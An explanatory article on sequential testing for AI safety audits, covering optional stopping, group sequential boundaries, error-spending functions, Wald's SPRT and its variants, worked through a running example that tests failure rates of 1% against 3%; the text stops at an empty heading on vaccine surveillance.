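# Sequential testing and stopping rules for ongoing AI safety audits

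## An audit that keeps running, and the trouble with repeated looks

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for analysing data while more is still coming in. Abraham Wald developed its best-known method during the Second World War to test munitions, and medical statisticians later applied the idea to clinical trials, which can end early if a drug plainly works. Safety audits of AI models work in much the same way. An auditor who checks a language model for dangerous or forbidden behaviour gets results over days or weeks, sometimes across several versions of the model, and reads them as they arrive. Someone must eventually decide whether the results are bad enough to halt the model, good enough to approve it, or too few to justify either.

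Many evaluators avoid deciding when to stop by fixing the amount of testing in advance, which can be expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions of every item, which takes a million calls to a single model. Pilditch objects that a uniform budget keeps spending calls on estimates that are already precise. Wanting to stop early is therefore often sensible, but ordinary statistical tests no longer have their stated error rates when the results determine when testing ends.

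### The stream of items

In the simplest audit, the auditor gives the model a series of cases, called items, and a grader (a person or another model) marks each outcome as a pass or a failure. An item may be a prompt, a conversation or a whole run of an AI agent. The auditor decides beforehand what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), for example, counts any output that violates a specified safety or refusal criterion. The record of the audit is a string of zeros and ones, with a one for each failure. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes a similar setup for models already in use, in which each interaction yields a score and the statistician watches the series of scores.

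The failure rate, p, is the probability that the model fails an item drawn from the audited population. The auditor cannot observe p directly. After n items, the auditor knows only the number of failures and can halt the model, approve it, or continue testing. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar three-way rule to a single prompt. The procedure keeps sampling answers until the margin of error around the share of bad ones lies entirely above or below a chosen limit.

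The auditor defines a wrong decision by setting two failure rates, a tolerated rate and a higher unacceptable rate. Halting a model whose true failure rate is at or below the tolerated rate is a false halt, and approving one whose true rate is at or above the unacceptable rate is a false approval. In the running example the two rates are 1% and 3%, so neither decision counts as an error for a model that fails 2% of the time. The auditor chooses the gap between the rates, and a narrower gap requires testing more items.

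### Two hypotheses to reject

A statistical test is a rule for deciding whether to reject a claim, called the null hypothesis. Rejecting the null when it is true is a type I error, and the test caps the probability of this error, usually at 5%. The power of the test is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false in some specified way. Testers usually base the decision on a p-value, which is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the p-value is at or below 5%, the result counts as "significant" and the tester rejects the null.

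An audit has two null hypotheses. To halt, the auditor must reject "the failure rate is at most 1%". To approve, the auditor must reject "the failure rate is at least 3%". Failing to show that a model is unsafe therefore doesn't show that it is safe. Suppose the model fails 2 items out of 100, a result consistent with either rate. If the true rate were 1%, two or more failures would occur 26% of the time, so the result doesn't justify halting. If the true rate were 3%, two or fewer would occur 42% of the time, so it doesn't justify approval either.

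Even a clean record can be weak evidence. A model that fails 3% of items has a 40% chance of passing 30 in a row, and it takes 99 items to bring that chance below 5%. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, gives the same warning about medicine, where readers tend to take a large p-value as evidence that two treatments are alike, although a small trial may have had little chance of detecting a difference.

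In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) build a framework on this asymmetry. They point out that finding a failure mode proves that a model is not robust, but passing a targeted test suite does not certify that it is. Their two hypotheses concern the model's worst subgroup of inputs and the auditor's ability to find it, whereas the running example here concerns an average rate. But their framework also requires a separate rejection for each verdict.

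### What one look would cost

Suppose the auditor will look at the results only once, at the end, and wants at most a 5% chance of halting a model with a 1% failure rate and at most a 5% chance of approving a model with a 3% failure rate. How many items must the auditor test?

With n items, the expected number of failures is 0.01n for the first model and 0.03n for the second. The auditor needs a cutoff between the two. Under the normal approximation, which treats the count of failures as bell-shaped, a 5% tail begins 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, so the cutoff must lie that far above 0.01n and also that far below 0.03n. Both conditions hold at once when

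n = [1.645 × (√(0.01 × 0.99) + √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 493.4,

which rounds up to 494 items. The expected counts are then about 5 failures and about 15, and the cutoff falls near 8.6. The auditor halts at 9 or more failures and approves at 8 or fewer. The test has 95% power, on this approximation, to halt a model whose failure rate is 3%.

The approximation is a little rough when failures are this rare. An exact binomial calculation for 494 items and a cutoff of 9 gives a false-halt probability of 6.3% and a false-approval probability of 3.9%. Getting both under 5% takes 521 items, with a halt at 10 failures. Still, 494 is the standard textbook answer and a fair benchmark for methods designed to finish sooner.

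### What many looks cost

The auditor might instead run the test every Friday on the data collected so far, halting the model if the result is significant and continuing to test if it isn't. This is optional stopping, which means ending or extending data collection because of what the data show. Her stopping rule, which determines from the results so far whether the audit ends, is "stop when significant", even if she never wrote it down.

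People often do this, even when they have a fixed plan. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of 40 cancer trials. The organisers of 34 had set the number of patients in advance, yet 33 had analysed the results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

The cost is a matter of calculation. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked it out in 1969 for tests at a nominal 5% level, repeated at equal intervals on accumulating data when the null hypothesis is true. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives their figure for five looks as 14.2%, and Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, gives 19.4% for ten. Pocock's table covers a wider range:

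| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

These numbers are for two-sided tests on normally distributed measurements, and others have reproduced them in different settings. Skovlund simulated survival data from 10,000 trials with no real difference between treatments and also got a false-positive rate of about 14% at five looks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports a rate of 37.6% for a simulated school experiment with a hundred looks. Doctors have had access to the ten-look figure for half a century. McPherson put it at nearly 20% in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

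Repeated looks raise the error rate even when every single test is sound, because they give the auditor more chances to reject. Suppose a model's failure rate is exactly 1%. Its count of failures wanders around one per hundred items, sometimes well above. At any one item that the auditor picks beforehand, the count lies above the 5% line with a probability of at most 5%. If she instead stops at the first crossing, she still rejects on every record that would have ended above the line, and she also rejects on those that would have come back down had she kept testing. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) puts this in symbols. Write P_n for the p-value after n observations and τ for the first n at which P_n ≤ α, where α is the nominal error rate. The probability that P_n ≤ α is at most α for every fixed n, but the probability that P_τ ≤ α is typically larger, because τ depends on the data.

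Because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones, false rejections accumulate more slowly than they would across independent tests. Five independent tests at 5% would produce at least one false rejection 23% of the time, compared with 14% for five overlapping looks. But the gap between the observed and the expected count, measured in standard deviations, keeps fluctuating however long the record grows, and given unlimited time it will pass any fixed threshold. Statisticians call this sampling to a foregone conclusion. The problem matters in finite audits too. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on website experiments, found error rates more than double the nominal level within 10,000 observations, even for a policy that took statistical power into account.

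Repeated testing raises the error rate less for pass-or-fail items than for continuous measurements, at least early on. In Ludbrook's table, testing after every observation for ten observations brings the error rate to 19.4% for normal data but only 5.5% for binary data, because ten binary results rarely reach significance. After a hundred observations, the binary figure is 22.7%.

In the running example, suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1%, so that any halt is a false one, and the auditor runs an exact one-sided 5% test after every item, up to item 494. She then halts if the first failure comes within the first 5 items, the second within 35, the third within 82, and so on up to the ninth within 471. A binomial calculation gives her about an 18% chance of a false halt, and well over half of that risk falls within the first 82 items. No sensible auditor would halt a model over one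 failure in five items, and one who waits for a hundred items before her first look runs a smaller risk. How much smaller depends on when and how often she looks, which auditors who peek informally don't record.

Likewise, an auditor who is keen to approve and repeatedly tests "the rate is at least 3%" will sometimes approve an unacceptable model after a lucky stretch. Reading the results daily does not change the error rates if the auditor always runs all 494 items before deciding.

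*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disagrees, arguing that if an inference concerns only the reported test, unreported looks do not affect its error rate. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how one data set bears on one hypothesis, but it is not enough for an audit, because the auditor halts the model on whichever look comes out significant, and the developer is exposed to the error rate of the whole series. The paper accepts that this overall rate cannot be calculated for an exploratory procedure if nobody specified the number of looks in advance. An outside reader cannot work it out from the results either, since nine failures in 471 items look the same whether the auditor planned to stop at 471 or stopped because the ninth failure had just come in.

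The arithmetic so far assumes that the items are independent, the failure rate stays constant, and the grader is always right. Real audits don't fully meet any of these assumptions. Auditors pick new items based on earlier results, developers replace the model halfway through, and graders make mistakes. Xie notes that users of deployed systems also change what they ask in response to earlier answers. The assumptions are worth keeping for now because repeated looks cause trouble even when all three hold.

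Statisticians have four main ways to deal with the problem of repeated looks. Group sequential designs fix the schedule of looks in advance and set a stricter threshold at each, so that the errors add up to 5% over the whole series. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two specified failure rates after every item and stops when the results favour one strongly enough. Anytime-valid methods replace the p-value with a measure of evidence, such as the e-value, whose error guarantee holds no matter when or why the auditor stops. Bayesians stop when their updated beliefs favour a decision, taking into account how serious each possible mistake would be. Some of them, like Anscombe (1963) in *Sequential Medical Trials*, hold that error rates are the wrong basis for interpreting data.

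## The case for fixing the looks in advance

The simplest way to avoid the problems of repeated looks is to look once. The auditor publishes a plan before running the first item, such as "521 items, halt at 10 failures, otherwise approve", and waits for all the results before deciding.

Anyone can check a plan with fixed looks. The developer knows beforehand which results would halt its model, and an outside reader only has to count items and failures. Nobody can suspect the auditor of stopping at a convenient moment. The estimate is also easy to read. If the model fails 5 of 521 items, the estimated failure rate is 1.0%, and the usual confidence interval applies without adjustment. Drug regulators value the same things. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the council that harmonises drug regulation across countries, asks sponsors to specify the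 number and timing of interim analyses, and the anticipated rule for acting on them, before a trial starts.

The drawback of this plan is, at the least, wasted testing. A model that fails a tenth of its items will have about 10 failures after 100 items, but the auditor would still run 421 more. Berry Consultants, a firm with a commercial interest in adaptive trials, complains that the ICH draft barely acknowledges the risk of continuing a fixed trial longer than necessary.

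### A few looks, each with a stricter threshold

Group sequential designs still fix the plan in advance but allow a few looks at the data. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes the procedure for clinical trials, and it carries over to audits with little change. The auditor chooses the number of looks, K, and divides the items into K equal batches. At look k, she takes all the data so far and computes Z(k), the gap between the observed and expected number of failures, measured in standard deviations. If Z(k) reaches the critical value for that look, she halts the model. Otherwise, she runs the next batch. If no look reaches its critical value, she does not reject the null.

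To set the critical values, a statistician assumes that the null is true for the model. For any proposed set of values, the statistician can then work out the probability that the record first crosses a critical value at look 1, at look 2, and so on. These probabilities add up to the error rate of the whole series, and the statistician adjusts the values until the sum is 5%.

Many sets of values satisfy that condition. Pocock proposed using the same value at every look. For five looks and a two-sided 5% error rate, that value is 2.41, compared with 1.96 for a single test. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a value that starts very high and falls with each look. For five looks, it is 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, list these values as 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

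Pocock's boundary stops sooner when the effect is large, but a final test statistic of 2.2, significant in a one-look test, is no longer significant, so the design needs more data. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a myeloma trial, reports a requirement of 838 patients with Pocock-type thresholds and 702 with O'Brien-Fleming ones. According to SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, Pocock himself does not recommend his boundary for stopping early to reject a null hypothesis, because the p-values at which it stops may not be persuasive. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary also suits an audit better because the first few hundred items may come from whichever test suite was ready first, and a strict early threshold protects against reading too much into them.

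### Five looks at the running example

The halting test in the running example is one-sided, with a 5% cap on false halts. For five looks, Lan and DeMets give a constant 2.12 for Pocock and 3.92, 2.77, 2.26, 1.96 and 1.75 for O'Brien-Fleming. With a look after every 100 items, the normal approximation turns these into counts of failures:

| Items so far | Failures expected at a 1% rate | Pocock: halt at | O'Brien-Fleming: halt at |
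|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 200 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

In the O'Brien-Fleming column, the auditor halts at any look where the model has failed about four more items than expected for a model with a 1% failure rate.

Both sets of thresholds were meant to hold the false-halt probability to 5%, but an exact binomial calculation puts it at 8.3% for Pocock and 8.7% for O'Brien-Fleming. Counts of rare failures are skewed, with a longer upper tail than the normal curve used to approximate them. The approximation is worst far out in the tail, where O'Brien-Fleming puts its first threshold, 3.92. A standard normal variable exceeds that value about 4 times in 100,000. A model with a 1% failure rate crosses the threshold if it fails five or more of its first 100 items, which happens about 3 times in 1,000, or nearly eighty times as often.

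The remedy is to compute with binomial probabilities from the start. Raising each O'Brien-Fleming threshold by one failure and looking every 104 items is enough. The same calculation leaves room for early approval, so the full plan looks like this:

| Items so far | Halt at | Approve at |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 6 or more | no approval yet |
| 208 | 7 or more | 0 |
| 312 | 8 or more | 2 or fewer |
| 416 | 9 or more | 5 or fewer |
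| 520 | 10 or more | 9 or fewer |

The false-halt probability is 4.7% and the false-approval probability is 4.9%. The audit takes about 380 items on average if the failure rate is 1% and about 295 if it is 3%. It never takes more than 520, compared with 521 for the one-look plan. The five looks therefore don't increase the maximum number of items here, partly by luck, because whole-number thresholds leave a little slack in both designs. But O'Brien-Fleming designs generally need few extra observations.

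### Spending the error as the data arrive

Equal batches are a nuisance in practice. Graders fall behind, or the committee that reads the results meets on the first Tuesday of the month. Lan and DeMets dealt with this by fixing the rate at which the design uses up its permitted error instead of the dates of the looks. Let t be the fraction of the planned items completed so far. A spending function α(t) rises from 0 at t = 0 to the full error rate α at t = 1, and it caps the probability of a false rejection up to that point. Two common choices imitate the older boundaries:

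O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, or 1.96 when α is 5%. After two fifths of the items, the first function has released 0.2 percentage points of the 5%, while the second has released 2.6. At each look, the statistician finds the critical value that uses up the error released since the previous look. That value depends only on the past and present looks, so the auditor doesn't need to know when the next look will be or how many will follow.

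An auditor could abuse this freedom by scheduling an extra look when the results are close to the stopping boundary. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states that the formal guarantee holds only if the timing of looks is independent of the results. DeMets and Lan report that the effect on the error rate is very small with the two functions above, even if the statistician more than doubles the frequency of looks after seeing a strong trend. They also cite Proschan and colleagues, who found that someone who tries hard enough can double the error rate, though not with the most common functions.

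A planned schedule also gives an audit a better chance of detecting an effect with the same amount of data. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) reports simulations of a trial in which a treatment raises the response rate from 30% to 45%, with up to 200 patients per arm. With five planned looks, a group sequential test detected the effect 87% of the time, and a test based on e-values detected it 69% of the time. With twenty looks, the figures were 86% and 72%. The e-value test detects the effect less often because it allows stopping at any time, a freedom that an auditor with a firm schedule would never use.

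In their simulation, the group sequential test's power also fell to 10% when the analyst looked after every pair of patients. This result deserves less trust, because the test's false-positive rate in that run was 4.3% against a target of 2.5%, so the calibration had failed. Lan and DeMets derived their O'Brien-Fleming function from a process watched continuously, and its final critical value for a 2.5% error rate is about 2.24, a threshold that is not hard to reach.

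### Stopping because the answer is already clear

Trials also stop for futility, when a positive result has become too unlikely to justify continuing. One measure of this is conditional power, the probability of eventually rejecting the null given the data so far and some assumed true effect. Suppose the model in the running example has no failures after 312 items. Even if its true failure rate were 3%, the chance of reaching a halt by item 520 would be only about 10%.

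When investigators give up on a positive result in a drug trial, the drug stays off the market, which usually settles the practical question. An audit still needs a separate rule for approval, given in the "approve at" column above. Trial designers usually set the two boundaries with a separate spending function for each kind of error, as *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* explains. The choice of function can decide the outcome. In the myeloma reanalysis, the Pocock-type design stopped for futility at the second interim look, while the O'Brien-Fleming design continued.

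A futility rule can be binding or non-binding, and software such as Stata's *gsbounds* has the user specify which. Under a binding rule, the statistician sets the rejection boundary on the assumption that the trial will stop if it crosses the futility line. Stopping there cuts off some trials that would have recovered and led to a false rejection later, so the rejection boundary can be slightly more lenient. But if the investigators cross the line and carry on anyway, the error rate may exceed its cap. Under a non-binding rule, the statistician sets the rejection boundary as if the futility line did not exist, so the error rate stays within its cap even if the investigators ignore the line.

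Auditors should prefer non-binding rules, because they will often have a reason to keep testing a model that looks fine. In the running example, ignoring every early approval and continuing towards item 520 raises the false-halt probability only from 4.7% to 4.8%, still under the cap.

### Boundaries as advice to a committee

In medicine, an independent monitoring committee usually reads the interim results and recommends whether to stop. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes the boundary as the point where the investigators and their monitoring board may "contemplate stopping".

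DeMets and Lan describe the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol on 3,837 patients. Its committee had planned seven looks with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds. The test statistic for the difference in deaths came close to the threshold at the fifth look, and at the sixth it reached 2.82, against a critical value of 2.23. The committee still debated at length, because stopping would leave unanswered whether patients should take the drug for five years or more, and then ended the trial almost a year early. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a spending function let the committee for that trial examine the data at unscheduled times, and it stopped the trial with under 10% of the expected events because the drugs were doing harm.

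Committees override the boundary in both directions. They have stopped trials over side effects when the main outcome had not crossed the boundary, and DeMets and Lan note that nobody can claim statistical significance in that case. They may also continue after a crossing, which lowers the probability of a false rejection. ICH recommends statistical methods that stay valid when a committee departs from the anticipated rule. An audit committee could also override its boundary. If a model crosses the halting line because of a cluster of near-identical prompts, the committee can ask for more items without raising the false-halt rate, although a possibly unsafe model stays in use in the meantime.

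### An audit with no last item

All of this depends on a planned total. The fraction t in a spending function has the planned number of items as its denominator, and an audit that runs for as long as the model is in service has no such number. The auditor also cannot keep testing against Pocock's constant threshold indefinitely. That would be "sampling to a foregone conclusion", since the test statistic would eventually cross the threshold even if the null hypothesis were true.

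Extending an audit after a near miss causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the 520 items end with nine failures, one short of a halt, and someone asks for another batch. The design has already used all its permitted error. If the auditor always grants the request in this situation, runs 104 more items and halts at eleven failures, the false-halt probability rises from 4.7% to 5.5%. This increase is small, but an auditor who extends once on request may well do so again, and then nobody can state the error rate.

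*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) describes how investigators can validly change a testing plan before it ends. At any interim point, they compute the probability, given the data so far, that the original plan would go on to reject a true null. They may then replace the rest of the plan with any new test that has at most that probability of false rejection.

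Suppose the model has failed eight of the first 416 items. Under the original plan, two more failures in the last 104 items would halt it, which has a 28% chance of happening if its true failure rate is 1%. The auditor may instead run 208 more items and halt the model at four more failures, because the chance of that at the same failure rate is only 16%. The new plan also keeps the cap on false approvals. From this point, it would approve a model with a 3% failure rate 13% of the time, compared with 18% under the original plan. The auditor must switch before seeing the last batch, because once the original plan has finished, the conditional probability of halting is either 0 or 1 and no allowance for error is left for an extension.

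Defenders of planning reply that an auditor can divide an open-ended audit into parts that end. She can set an error budget for each year (or each release of the model), or run to a maximum sample and then start a new plan. Both work, but they have drawbacks. With an error budget of 5% a year, a model whose failure rate stays at the tolerated level has a 23% chance of at least one false halt in five years. Capping the five-year risk at 5% means allowing about 1% a year, and by the normal approximation a one-look test then needs 656 items a year instead of 494. Starting a new plan also discards evidence. The nine failures that nearly halted the model are left out of the next plan, even if the next batch begins badly.

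### Reading the failure rate after an early stop

A design can control both error rates and still give a misleading estimate of the failure rate. ICH explains that a trial that may stop early for a striking result tends to stop when the data are extreme. In the running example, a halt at the first look requires at least six failures in 104 items, so the observed rate is at least 5.8% whatever the true rate is. For a model with a true failure rate of 3%, the observed rate averages 6.4% in audits that halt at the first look and 3.4% over all audits. Early approvals bias the estimate downward, since every model approved at item 208 has an observed failure rate of zero.

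One way to correct the estimate is to calculate the average estimate the design would produce at each possible true failure rate, then choose the rate whose average matches the observed estimate. If the auditor stops at 208 items with seven failures, the raw estimate is 3.4%. The design produces that estimate on average when the true rate is 3%, so the corrected estimate is about 3%.

Confidence intervals and p-values need a similar correction. DeMets and Lan describe a method that ranks possible outcomes by when the trial stopped as well as by how extreme the data were. Ten failures in 520 items would have a p-value of 3.9% in a one-look test of the 1% rate. Under the five-look plan, every earlier halt counts as at least as extreme, which raises the p-value to 4.7%. Jennison and Turnbull's simpler method replaces the usual 1.96 in each look's interval with that look's critical value. This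 makes the early intervals very wide, especially with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds. In the slides *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, Bretz, Rantell and Koch write that regulators expect "limited to no bias" in a trial's main estimate. Auditors who publish a failure rate after an early halt should also publish the corrected rate. Otherwise, readers will compare the uncorrected rate with rates from full-length audits as if they were equivalent.

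## The case for testing two named failure rates: the sequential probability ratio test

Unlike group sequential designs, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) doesn't need a planned total number of items. The auditor names the tolerated and unacceptable failure rates, updates one number after every item, and stops when that number is high enough to halt the model or low enough to approve it. This rule limits both false halts and false approvals. Defenders of the test add that naming two rates is no extra burden, since the auditor already needed both to calculate the one-look test's sample size of 494 items.

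Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University. Testing ammunition destroys it, so an inspector has good reason to stop as soon as the results are clear. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented the full theory in June 1945. A companion article for practitioners, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945), explains that the investigator decides what risks of a wrong decision to accept. The two risks correspond to two chosen values of some quantity, such as the percentage of cases with a given characteristic. In a safety audit, that quantity can be a model's failure rate.

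### One number, updated after every item

The number is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record so far if the failure rate is 3%, divided by its probability if the rate is 1%. It starts at 1. A failure is three times as probable at the higher rate, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 3. Each pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. After n items with k failures, the ratio is

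Λ = 3^k × (0.97/0.99)^(n − k).

Let α be the permitted probability of a false halt and β the permitted probability of a false approval. The auditor halts the model when Λ reaches (1 − β)/α, approves it when Λ falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise runs another item. With both probabilities at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19.

These boundaries limit both kinds of error. Every record on which the test halts the model is at least 19 times as probable at a 3% failure rate as at a 1% rate. The chance of halting is the sum of these records' probabilities, so it is also at least 19 times as high at 3% as at 1%. Since no probability exceeds 1, the chance of halting a model with a 1% rate is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The same argument limits the chance of approving a model with a 3% rate to 5.3%. If Λ always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would become equations, and solving them for the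 boundaries gives Wald's two formulas. In practice Λ jumps a little past the boundary, so the actual error rates differ somewhat from α and β, but their sum never exceeds α + β. The argument doesn't depend on when the test stops, so the auditor can check Λ after every item.

The rule also works if the true failure rate is neither of the two named rates. At a true rate r, each item multiplies Λ by 0.98 + 2.02r on average, which is at most 1 when r is at or below 1%. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses an SPRT to check whether an AI agent can safely reuse stored reasoning, proves that the limit on false alarms holds even if the rate drifts, as long as it never exceeds the tolerated rate.

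In the running example, the rule reduces to a short table:

| Failures so far | Halt if the latest failure came by item | Approve on reaching item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 145 |
| 1 | – | 200 |
| 2 | – | 254 |
| 3 | 20 | 309 |
| 4 | 75 | 364 |
| 5 | 129 | 419 |
| 10 | 404 | 693 |

A model that passes its first 145 items gets approval, and each failure delays approval by about 55 items. Three failures within the first 20 items halt the model. An auditor running an ordinary 5% test after every item would halt it after a single failure in the first 5.

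### How many items it takes

Wald estimated the average length of the test by dividing the average final value of ln Λ by its average change per item. At a 1% failure rate, ln Λ changes by an average of 0.01 × ln 3 + 0.99 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ −0.0092 per item. It ends near −ln 19 in 95% of audits and near +ln 19 in the other 5%, so its average final value is about −2.65 and the test takes about 287 items on average. At a 3% failure rate, ln Λ rises by an average of 0.0132 per item, and the test takes about 201 items on average. The one-look test needs about 494 items in either case.

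These estimates ignore the overshoot at the boundary, which matters when failures are rare. A failure triples Λ and can carry it well past 19, while a pass lowers it by only 2%. An exact calculation gives averages of 297 and 230 items, a false-halt probability of 3.5% and a false-approval probability of 5.0%. The SPRT still needs considerably fewer items than the exact one-look plan, which uses 521, or the five-look plan, which averages about 380 and 295. Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, found a similar gap between nominal and actual error rates when they simulated the test on normally distributed data. With Wald's boundaries set for 5%, both error rates were about 3.8%.

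In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, at either of the two named failure rates, no test whose error probabilities are both at least as low as the SPRT's needs fewer items on average. For given error rates, the same test is therefore the quickest on average whether the model is good or bad, so there is no trade-off between approving good models quickly and halting bad ones quickly.

The theorem concerns average sample sizes only at the two named failure rates, but people sometimes claim more for it. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses an SPRT to decide when a panel of language models has debated a question for long enough. In simulation, the panel stopped after 2.38 rounds on average, compared with a fixed five. A minimax test would keep the largest average sample size as low as possible. The SPRT does not do this, although the paper calls Wald's result a "minimax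 property".

### Models that fall between the two rates

The test takes longest on average when the model's failure rate lies between the two named rates. At about 1.8%, the upward effect of failures on Λ and the downward effect of passes cancel out on average, so Λ reaches a boundary only by chance. The average there is about 438 items, although Wald's approximation gives 387. That is still below 521, but about 7% of audits of such a model would run past 1,000 items, and no fixed number of items guarantees that the test will end.

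The auditor uses the most test items on models whose failure rates fall between the two named rates, even though neither decision would be an error for those models. Benchmark comparisons have the same problem. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper ways to evaluate language models, sequential methods may need almost the full benchmark to separate two models of similar ability.

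Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test minimises the worst-case average number of trials. Gary Lorden later proposed an approximate solution, the 2-SPRT, which adds a third failure rate between the two named ones. The auditor halts when the record favours the middle rate strongly enough over the tolerated rate, and approves when it favours the middle rate strongly enough over the unacceptable one. If the model's true failure rate is near the middle rate, both comparisons eventually favour the middle rate, which keeps the test from running too long.

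Stepanov and Novikov simulated both tests 20,000 times at each of three true values, again with normal data, and set the 2-SPRT's thresholds to match the SPRT's actual error rates. Halfway between the hypotheses, the 2-SPRT reduced the average sample from 42.4 to 37.1 and the longest run from 384 to 77. At the two named values, it raised the average from about 24 to 27. An auditor with a deadline would probably accept that increase, but one who expects most models to be clearly good or clearly bad would do better with the SPRT. The gain on pass-or-fail data seems similar in size. For rates of 30% and 50%, Stepanov and Novikov report a worst-case average sample of 50.8 for a calibrated SPRT and 45.2 for a test they optimised numerically.

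### Capping the length

A simpler remedy is to truncate the test by setting a maximum number of items in advance. If the test reaches that maximum without Λ crossing a boundary, the auditor halts the model when Λ is above 1 and approves it when Λ is below 1.

Suppose she caps the running example at 521 items. At the cap, Λ is above 1 if the model has failed ten or more items, which is also the cutoff in the one-look plan. About 11% of audits reach the cap if the failure rate is 1%, and about 7% do if it is 3%. The evidence in these audits is weak, so some of the forced decisions are wrong, which raises the false-halt probability from 3.5% to 5.0% and the false-approval probability from 5.0% to 6.9%. The average number of items tested falls slightly, to about 279 if the failure rate is 1% and 217 if it is 3%.

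A higher cap raises the error probabilities less. With a cap of 1,000 items, few audits of models at either named rate are still undecided, and each error probability rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The auditor could also report "undecided" at the cap instead of forcing a decision. With a cap of 521 items, the two error probabilities would then be 3.2% and 4.4%, lower than without a cap, because some audits that would have ended in a wrong decision now end without one. But somebody would still have to decide whether a model stays in use after an undecided audit.

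### When the auditor cannot name the unacceptable rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object that the SPRT applies only when the distributions under both hypotheses are known. This condition is easy to meet for independent items marked pass or fail, because naming a failure rate fixes the whole distribution. It is much harder to meet if the grader scores each answer for severity from 0 to 10, because the auditor must then specify how often a tolerable model and an unacceptable model would each get every score.

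Even with pass-or-fail items, the auditor may have no particular unacceptable rate in mind. She knows that 1% is tolerable and wants to catch anything much worse. If she tests 1% against 3% and the true rate is 10%, the test halts the model after about 37 items on average, only about 12 more than the 25 or so needed if she had named 10%. Naming too high a rate is the bigger risk, because the test may then approve a model that fails 3% of the time.

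The mixture SPRT averages the likelihood ratio over several unacceptable rates, with weights fixed in advance, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a single rate. Suppose she puts half the weight on 3% and half on 10%. She can halt when the average reaches 20, and Ville's inequality, which applies to running averages of this kind, keeps the false-halt probability at or below 5% however long she continues. Two failures in the first 13 items are then enough to halt the model, whereas the original test requires three. But if the model's true failure rate is 3%, half the weight is on the wrong rate, so an eighth failure must come by item 257 to cause a halt, rather than by item 294 as in the original test.

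For data with two outcomes, the weights can also form a continuous curve. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a beta distribution cut off at the null value, so only rates on the far side of the null count as alternatives. Stepanov and Novikov report that commercial platforms for website experiments run mixture SPRTs on live data. A variant in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) treats small effects as equivalent to none. In 2,000 simulated runs per setting, its false-positive rate stayed within the stated limit, but the test was slow and often missed real effects when the range of negligible effects was narrow. An auditor who sets her two rates close together should expect the same problems.

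The maximised SPRT, or MaxSPRT, instead uses the failure rate that best fits the data so far. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published it in 2011 for monitoring drugs and vaccines. At each look, the analyst estimates that rate and computes its likelihood ratio against the null. If the estimate is no higher than the null rate, the analyst sets the log of the ratio to zero. With a null rate of 1%, five failures in 100 items give a ratio of about 35 for a 3% rate, but about 62 for the best-fitting rate, 5%.

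Because the best-fitting rate always gives the largest ratio, a threshold of 19 would produce too many false halts. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that the analyst computes a higher critical value before surveillance starts, based on the number of looks and the expected amount of data at each. With MaxSPRT, the auditor doesn't have to name a bad rate but must plan the schedule of looks in advance, which the original SPRT didn't require. MaxSPRT also has no lower boundary, so an auditor who wants to approve the model needs a separate test.

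### Vaccine surveillance

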